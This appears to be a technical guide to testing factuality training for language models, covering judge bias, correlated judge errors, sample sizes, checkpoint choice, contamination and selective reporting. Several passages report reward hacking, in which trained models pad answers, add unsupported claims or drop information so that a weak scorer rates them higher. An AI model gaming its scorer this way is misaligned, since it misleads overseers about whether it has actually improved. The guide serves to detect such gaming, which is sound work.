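Training and test can share prompts, a judge model or a scoring method, and each of these can hide a different fault.

If training and test use the same or very similar prompts, a gain may be limited to the subjects and kinds of question the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues had a language model write their training prompts and showed it examples from the part of LongFact that isn't used for testing. The LongFact test prompts may therefore resemble the training prompts more than those in the other five test sets do. But LongFact had the smallest gain, at 19.4 points, and FACTORY-Hard had the largest, at 32.6. If the resemblance had inflated the results, you would expect LongFact to have the largest gain. The original model had already scored 60.0% on LongFact, which left less room to improve, but overlap in the prompts doesn't account for most of the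 gain.

New topics are an easy remedy that every test should include, but they don't help with faults in the scorer. A model that has learned to pad its answers with true generalities will also do so on new topics, and VeriScore will again give it credit.

### What a new judge can reveal

A test that uses the same judge model as training can hide that model's errors and biases. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both large models judge the results. Each judge tended to favour the small model trained on its own answers. For Mistral-7B, the win rate a judge gave its own student was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates, roughly the bias you would see if one judge gave a student 62% and the other gave it 38%. The bias fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the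 same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when it came from an older series.

In another version, the large models only chose the better of two existing answers instead of writing the training answers, and the researchers used DPO on the resulting pairs. The bias was 5.2%. This setup is closer to the F-DPO experiment, where GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the tuned models, so reusing a judge may matter less there than the 23.6% suggests. The size of the bias also depends on the models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, Li and colleagues found almost no bias for Mistral-7B.

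The judges could rarely identify which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge to ignore such a connection is unlikely to work. Part of the bias seems to come from style, since the bias in one comparison fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style.

A weak judge can do more harm than a biased one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. A judge set the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer to that question should contain. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. Three stronger models from different companies then scored the same answers with the same rubrics.

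With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the score from the three stronger models levelled off. Among the items that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied on medical questions, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The rejected items often asked for two things when the answer supplied only one. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share that all three rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

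The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. Using a new judge is therefore a good way to fix errors specific to the old one.

### What a new method can reveal

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a fault that changing the judge would not have exposed. They asked the three stronger models to compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

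On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but fell by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. The rise in incorrect claims suggests that length wasn't the only problem, although judges without a rubric may dislike long answers, and no people checked these comparisons.

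The test in the Meta experiment has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues used their fast version of VeriScore only for training and the original for testing, which they call partial evidence that their model hadn't just adapted to one version of the program. Using two versions does make it less likely that the gain depends on a quirk of the model that scored the training answers. But both versions count supported claims using evidence from Google searches, and neither measures relevance. The original VeriScore, which played no part in training, still gave its highest score, 74.5%, to the padded answers of the model trained on precision and detail.

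The win rate for the main model has a similar weakness. Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance during training and GPT-4o judged helpfulness in the test, but both picked the better of the new answer and one from the original model. If both judges favor the same layout or tone, the model could have gained wins by learning to use it. This matters less for the versions trained without the relevance term, because their reward didn't depend on a preference judge.

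Using a second source of evidence changes the method a little more. If the reward relies on web search, a model may learn to prefer claims that many websites repeat, including popular mistakes. Checking the test answers against an encyclopedia or a textbook could reveal this. The developer should compare the gains measured with each source rather than the raw scores, since a smaller source will support fewer claims from both versions of the model. But an encyclopedia would also have confirmed the facts about immigration law, so the developer still needs a separate check of relevance.

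Human checkers can judge truth and relevance together. Chen and colleagues list their lack of human validation as a limitation. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per answer, so checking 100 answers from the original model and 100 from the tuned one would cost about $800. If precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. That is too wide to confirm a small improvement but easily narrow enough to confirm one of 23 points. The FactTune researchers ran a human check, which confirmed their biography gain but reduced the measured medical gain by a third.

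Human checkers need instructions that let them catch errors the scorer misses. If a developer gives them only the extracted claims and the search results that VeriScore used, they will catch its misreadings but not irrelevant claims or evidence missing from the search results. They should see the question and the whole answer, and be free to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Isn't a different scorer just a worse one?

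Developers usually train with the best scorer available to them. If they have to test with a different one, it may agree with human judgments less often, and it isn't obvious why they should trust it more.

A scorer's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will judge a tuned model, because training changes the answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in the random choices made during their training. Within each set, the reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but they increasingly disagreed about how to rank a language model's answers as it was trained against one of them. The reward model used in that training was no longer a neutral measure, because the language model had adapted to its particular mistakes. A somewhat less accurate scorer that the language model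 has never trained against can therefore provide better evidence.

Two imperfect scorers give stronger evidence than one if they have different faults. Suppose each shows a gain for 80% of methods that really improve factuality and for 20% of methods that only exploit a scorer. If, before testing, a method has a 50% chance of really improving factuality, a gain on one scorer raises this to 80%. If the scorers err independently, both will show a gain for 64% of the real improvements and only 4% of the others, so a gain on both raises the chance to 94%. If they always make the same errors, the chance stays at 80%.

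Automatic judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten language-model judges were wrong about the same pairs of answers. The average correlation between their errors was $\rho = 0.21$. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

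which gives about 3.5 for the ten judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate than those ten, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. If the two scorers in the example had errors correlated at 0.56, agreement between them would raise the chance to about 85%, which is not much better than one scorer alone.

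Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which is a reason to switch companies. But it also found that accurate models share more errors, whoever made them, and Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's. Using a different type of program may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges were correlated with those of another kind of judge, called decision models.

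Mixing strong and weak judges helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%), so accuracy depends on more than the judges' independence. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to identify which mistakes the judges share.

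Some shared errors appear only after training. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that were faithful to a source article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This happened with each of five reward models and with the average of their scores. All five gave high scores to summaries that contained little information, so their agreement did not reveal the problem, but counting the supported facts in each summary would have.

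When a second scorer shows no gain, the developer still has to find out which scorer is wrong. The quickest way is to read the answers the two scorers disagree on most. In the Meta experiment, those would probably have included answers like the one about Leon Wildes, and a reader would have needed only a few to see the problem.

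## How do you choose and run the test for a given method?

A developer who has already seen the results can easily find reasons to prefer the benchmark with the best one. It is safer to plan the test before training ends, in this order:

1. State the target property in one sentence.
2. Write down what the training signal rewards.
3. List other changes that could raise the score.
4. Choose a primary benchmark that separates those changes from the target property.
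5. Add an independent scorer and guardrail tests.
6. Fix the metric, the comparison models and the rule for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training).

### Planning the test for an invented method

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer history questions more accurately. The developer samples several long answers to each of 4,000 questions, checks their claims with VeriScore, and runs DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher factual precision.

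The target property could be that when the model answers a history question in several paragraphs, a smaller share of its checkable claims is false and the answer still covers what the user asked. SimpleQA and AlpacaEval would then be unsuitable as the primary benchmark, because SimpleQA has only short answers and most AlpacaEval prompts don't call for facts.

The training signal rewards answers in which web search results support a high share of the claims. It doesn't reward answering the question fully, and it counts a true claim as an error if the search missed it. The model could raise its score by writing less, adding true generalities, or choosing facts that many websites repeat. If VeriScore's extractor skips vague statements, the model could also hedge, and if the metric leaves out answers without claims, it could decline difficult questions.

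For the primary benchmark, the developer writes 400 questions about people and events that don't appear in the training pairs. The developer uses factual precision as the main metric, counting irrelevant claims as unsupported and scoring empty answers as zero. The developer also reports word counts, supported claims and refusals to detect most other changes in the answers.

As an independent check, people will judge 100 of the answers and may look for evidence anywhere. One guardrail test is the win rate on AlpacaEval. Another should measure completeness. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes completeness as much less studied than precision in long answers and introduces GAMUT, a benchmark for it. The developer could also list the essential facts for some of the history questions and count how many each answer includes.

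Other training signals need different tests.

| What the training signal rewards | Primary benchmark | Guardrail test | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher share of supported claims in long answers | VeriScore precision and supported claims, on new subjects and new kinds of prompt | Helpfulness, completeness, and questions with a false premise | People who see the question and the whole answer |
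| Correct short answers over wrong ones | SimpleQA Verified accuracy, with search off | Wrong answers and abstentions; precision of long answers | Another question set and another grader |
| "I don't know" over a wrong answer | AA-Omniscience, with right, wrong and declined answers all reported | False refusals on PreciseWikiQA | Questions about invented things |
| Corrections of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA with written answers, graded for truth and informativeness | Questions on which the popular belief is true | New misconceptions, with human graders |
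| Agreement with a supplied source | FACTS Grounding | Share of the source's main facts that the answer includes | People who compare the answer with the source |
| Correct answers about newly taught documents | New questions about those documents, without showing them to the model | Older facts and general knowledge | Questions written by people who haven't seen the training questions |

The guardrail for misconceptions is there because a model could learn to contradict every popular belief and still do well on TruthfulQA, which mostly asks about false beliefs.

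### Baselines that isolate the cause

A gain over the untuned model shows that something in the method raised the score, but not that the factual labels did. The developer can test whether the labels contributed by training two more models.

One control model is trained with ordinary DPO on the same prompts, using pairs labelled for general quality. If its factuality improves just as much, the factual labels probably weren't the cause. A second, length-matched control is trained on pairs with the same difference in length but no difference in factual precision. Shorter answers tend to be more precise even without training, so the factual method needs to beat this control. Another way to control for length, which needs no extra training, is to ask the untuned model for answers as long as the tuned model's.

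If a method fine-tunes the model on example answers before preference tuning, the developer should also test the model between the two stages. Amatya and colleagues did this when they reran five factuality methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The later stage, either preference tuning or reinforcement learning, changed the precision of long answers by less than three points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

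The complete methods did little better. Only two results were significantly above the untuned model's, and one came from a model whose biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims. The researchers trained each method once, with small sets of added weights and less training than the original papers used, so the methods may work better as published. Even so, the results show why a developer can't rely on gains others measured with a different base model and scorer.

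Baselines also need to be tested fairly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had underreported the baselines. A developer can make a similar mistake by trying ten learning rates for the new method and only one for ordinary DPO.

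### How many questions are enough?

The tuned and untuned models should answer the same questions, so that the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose there are 1,000 short questions and tuning changes the outcome on 20% of them. It turns 115 wrong answers into right ones and 85 right answers into wrong ones, a gain of 3 percentage points. If $b$ answers improve and $c$ get worse out of $n$, the standard error of the gain is

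$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 1.41 points here. The gain is about 2.1 standard errors, and a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If the developer instead treated the two scores as independent and accuracy was near 50%, the standard error would be 2.24 points and the same gain would look like noise.

A test of this size could still easily miss a real improvement. If the true gain is 3 points, 1,000 questions would give a significant result only about 57% of the time. Miller gives a formula for planning the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it is

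$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. For right-or-wrong scoring, $V$ is roughly the share of questions whose outcome changes. With $V = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the developer needs about 1,740 questions.

The developer can estimate $V$ with a small pilot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. For two models with accuracy near $p$, $V$ is usually close to $p(1-p)$, or about 0.2 when accuracy is 72%. A tuned model may be more similar to its original than the models in most pairs are to each other, in which case the developer would need fewer questions.

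Some of the noise comes from the choice of questions and some from randomness in the model's answers. Wang found that the randomness usually contributes more when models are compared question by question (pairing), so it helps to sample several answers to each question and average their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between typical models was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. These figures come from tests of correctness, so the benefit could differ for long factual answers.

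Averaging doesn't reduce errors that a judge makes consistently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined how results vary with the judge model and the wording of its instructions. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for this variation. A developer can check for the problem by regrading some answers with another judge and reworded instructions.

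### Why long answers count once each

A long answer may contain 30 claims, but these aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. A model that confuses two historical figures can get a dozen related claims wrong, and one missing web page can make the scorer reject several true ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses a standard formula from survey research for this problem. If each group has $m$ items whose scores correlate at $r$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

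$$1 + r(m-1)$$

compared with independent items.

Suppose 200 answers contain 30 claims each, 70% of the claims are supported, and claims from the same answer correlate at 0.2. Treating all 6,000 claims as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Correlation within answers multiplies the variance by 6.8, which raises the standard error to 1.5 points. The 6,000 claims provide about as much information as 880 independent ones.

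The developer should calculate precision for each answer, subtract the untuned model's precision from the tuned model's on the same prompt, and average these differences. The standard error then depends on how much the differences vary from prompt to prompt, and its calculation should treat prompts about the same person or event as a group.

### Which checkpoint counts?

A model can improve early in training and get worse later, so a method's score may depend on which checkpoint is tested. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter in an experiment with newly taught facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic text based on 265 articles. They then made preference pairs from questions about the articles, with a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser.

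About two thirds of the losing answers were factually correct and differed from the winners only in style. Ordinary DPO would make these correct answers less likely. SD-DPO reverses these pairs so that the model's own correct answer wins. If a share $p$ of the pairs have a wrong losing answer, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. With $p = 1/3$, the weight is one half. There are two reversed pairs for each ordinary one, so at the start of training their pressure away from the reference answers' style cancels the ordinary pairs' pressure towards it.

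The researchers tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the same articles, without showing it the articles. This suits the goal of teaching the model what the articles say, but it doesn't measure whether the model became more factual in general. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because accuracy on TruthfulQA, a guardrail test, fell from 52.5% to 44.4% after training on the synthetic text, then to 41.8% after SD-DPO.

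The table gives accuracy on the questions about the articles. SamPO is a version of DPO that corrects for length by counting the same number of tokens (words or parts of words) from both answers in a pair. All the preference-tuned versions used the same learning rate.

| Version | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% |
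| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| SD-DPO, main run | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| SD-DPO, average of three runs | 58.6% | 56.8% |

The main run was 3.0 points above the starting model at its best checkpoint, halfway through the data. But the three runs ended with an average gain of only 0.6 points, and one finished below the starting model. With twice the learning rate, accuracy fell from 56.6% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Yamamoto and Kawahara report both the best and final results and attribute the late drop to too much training, since accuracy with ordinary DPO fell by a similar amount at that learning rate.

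The researchers scored every checkpoint on all 4,609 questions and describe no separate set for choosing the best one. They therefore appear to have used the test questions to choose the checkpoint, which would make its score too high on average. They estimate that scores vary by about one point between repeated runs. If four equally good checkpoints had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about one point too high on average.

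Choosing the best checkpoint probably doesn't explain all of SD-DPO's gain. Ordinary DPO's reported result also came from its best checkpoint, and it didn't beat the starting model. Yamamoto and Kawahara list the halfway checkpoint as the best in all three SD-DPO runs. If they had chosen it from the main run alone, the other two runs would still average 58.2%, two points above the starting model. But SamPO's single run ended higher than the average SD-DPO run, so SD-DPO's advantage over a length-corrected baseline is uncertain.

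The scoring rule can also change which method scores higher. The researchers scored an answer only if a program could read a choice of A, B, C or D from it. This excluded about 7% of SD-DPO's answers at its best checkpoint but less than 1% of SamPO's. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, accuracy would be roughly 55% for SD-DPO and 57% for SamPO, reversing their order. An unreadable answer isn't necessarily a factual error, so either rule is defensible, and the developer needs to choose one before seeing the scores.

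A developer could avoid the checkpoint problem by always testing the final model, or by choosing the checkpoint on questions about 65 of the articles and testing it on questions about the other 200. In the history example, the developer writes 100 extra questions for choosing the checkpoint and leaves them out of the final test.

### Contamination

Test questions that get into the training data can make a weak model look excellent. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this by training versions of T5, an older, much smaller model, on public test sets. One version scored 95.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the best model on the public leaderboard scored 80.9%.

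In a test of preference tuning, contamination is most misleading when benchmark questions appear in the preference pairs. Only the tuned model was trained on those questions, so the measured gain may be memorisation.

The developer should search the pairs for copies and close paraphrases of the test questions. In another experiment, on facts that change over time, Yamamoto and Kawahara found that 3.5% of the test questions matched a training question word for word. Removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. However, Yamamoto and Kawahara had generated both sets of questions from the same templates, and an exact search misses paraphrases.

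A benchmark can also lose value without any leak. Bean and colleagues warn that when researchers keep developing methods to improve on the same benchmark, the methods become suited to that test. This can also happen within one project if a developer tries twenty versions of a method and keeps the one with the highest test score.

### The temptation to report only the good results

*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective reporting as a well-documented problem, in which companies publish their models' strong benchmark results and leave out weaker ones. This would be easy to do with factuality methods, since each of the five that Amatya and colleagues compared beat the untuned model on at least one measure. FactGRPO is their name for the VeriScore-based reinforcement learning from the Meta experiment. KnowRL and FAITH are reinforcement-learning methods that give credit for abstaining.

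| Method | A result to advertise | A result to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Correct share of attempted SimpleQA questions: 18.1% to 21.5% | SimpleQA accuracy: 3.4% to 3.2% |
| FactAlign | TruthfulQA accuracy: 41.6% to 43.5% | Biography precision: 35.1% to 34.3% |
| KnowRL | Supported claims per AlpacaFact answer: 19.9 to 20.8 | Biography precision: 35.1% to 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | SimpleQA accuracy: 3.4% to 5.2% | TruthfulQA accuracy: 41.6% to 23.1% |
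| FAITH | Biography precision: 35.1% to 37.4% | Supported claims per biography: 12.0 to 0.4 |

None of the advertised gains is statistically significant, but a developer who ran enough tests would eventually find one that was. If a method has no effect, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Holm's correction therefore requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The smallest of ten p-values must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on until one fails.

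In *evalci*, a software library for these calculations, Chandrahas (2026) applied the correction to nine models' published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, even though the benchmark has 14,042 questions. A question-by-question comparison might have confirmed more of the gaps, but the published scores didn't allow one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to several models that answered the same questions.

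The simplest protection is to write down one primary metric before the test and publish all the other results with it. Guardrail tests also need a limit on acceptable loss, set in advance, because a small, non-significant loss doesn't prove that nothing got worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets beforehand the largest change that would count as no meaningful difference. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, where any effect would mean something is wrong with the test.

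### Results for the invented method

The history developer decides in advance that the factual method must beat the length-matched control on precision and keep the confidence interval for its AlpacaEval win rate above 45%. The results below are invented. They use the last checkpoint of each of the two baselines, as the developer's rule requires, and the factual method's checkpoint chosen on the 100 extra questions.

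 This favours the factual method slightly, so the developer also tests its last checkpoint and finds a precision of 69% instead of 70%.

| Version | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60% | 24 | 16 | 420 | 50% |
| Ordinary DPO | 58% | 26 | 19 | 480 | 61% |
| Length-matched control | 63% | 17 | 10 | 300 | 42% |
| Factual DPO | 70% | 19 | 8 | 300 | 46% |

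Factual DPO is 10 points more precise than the untuned model, but the length-matched control gains 3 points just by writing less, so the remaining 7 points are a better estimate of what the factual labels added. If the per-prompt difference in precision between Factual DPO and the control has a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error over 400 prompts is about 2.5 points, so the 7-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The human checkers found a 6-point gain over the control on their 100 prompts, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which supports the result but leaves its size uncertain.

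The method fails the guardrail test. With 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the interval around its 46% win rate runs from about 42.6% to 49.4%, so the developer can't rule out a loss larger than the limit. The control does even worse, which suggests that judges mainly dislike the shorter answers. The developer could rebuild the pairs so that preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths, then train again. The second version will need new test questions, because the results on these 400 have influenced its design.
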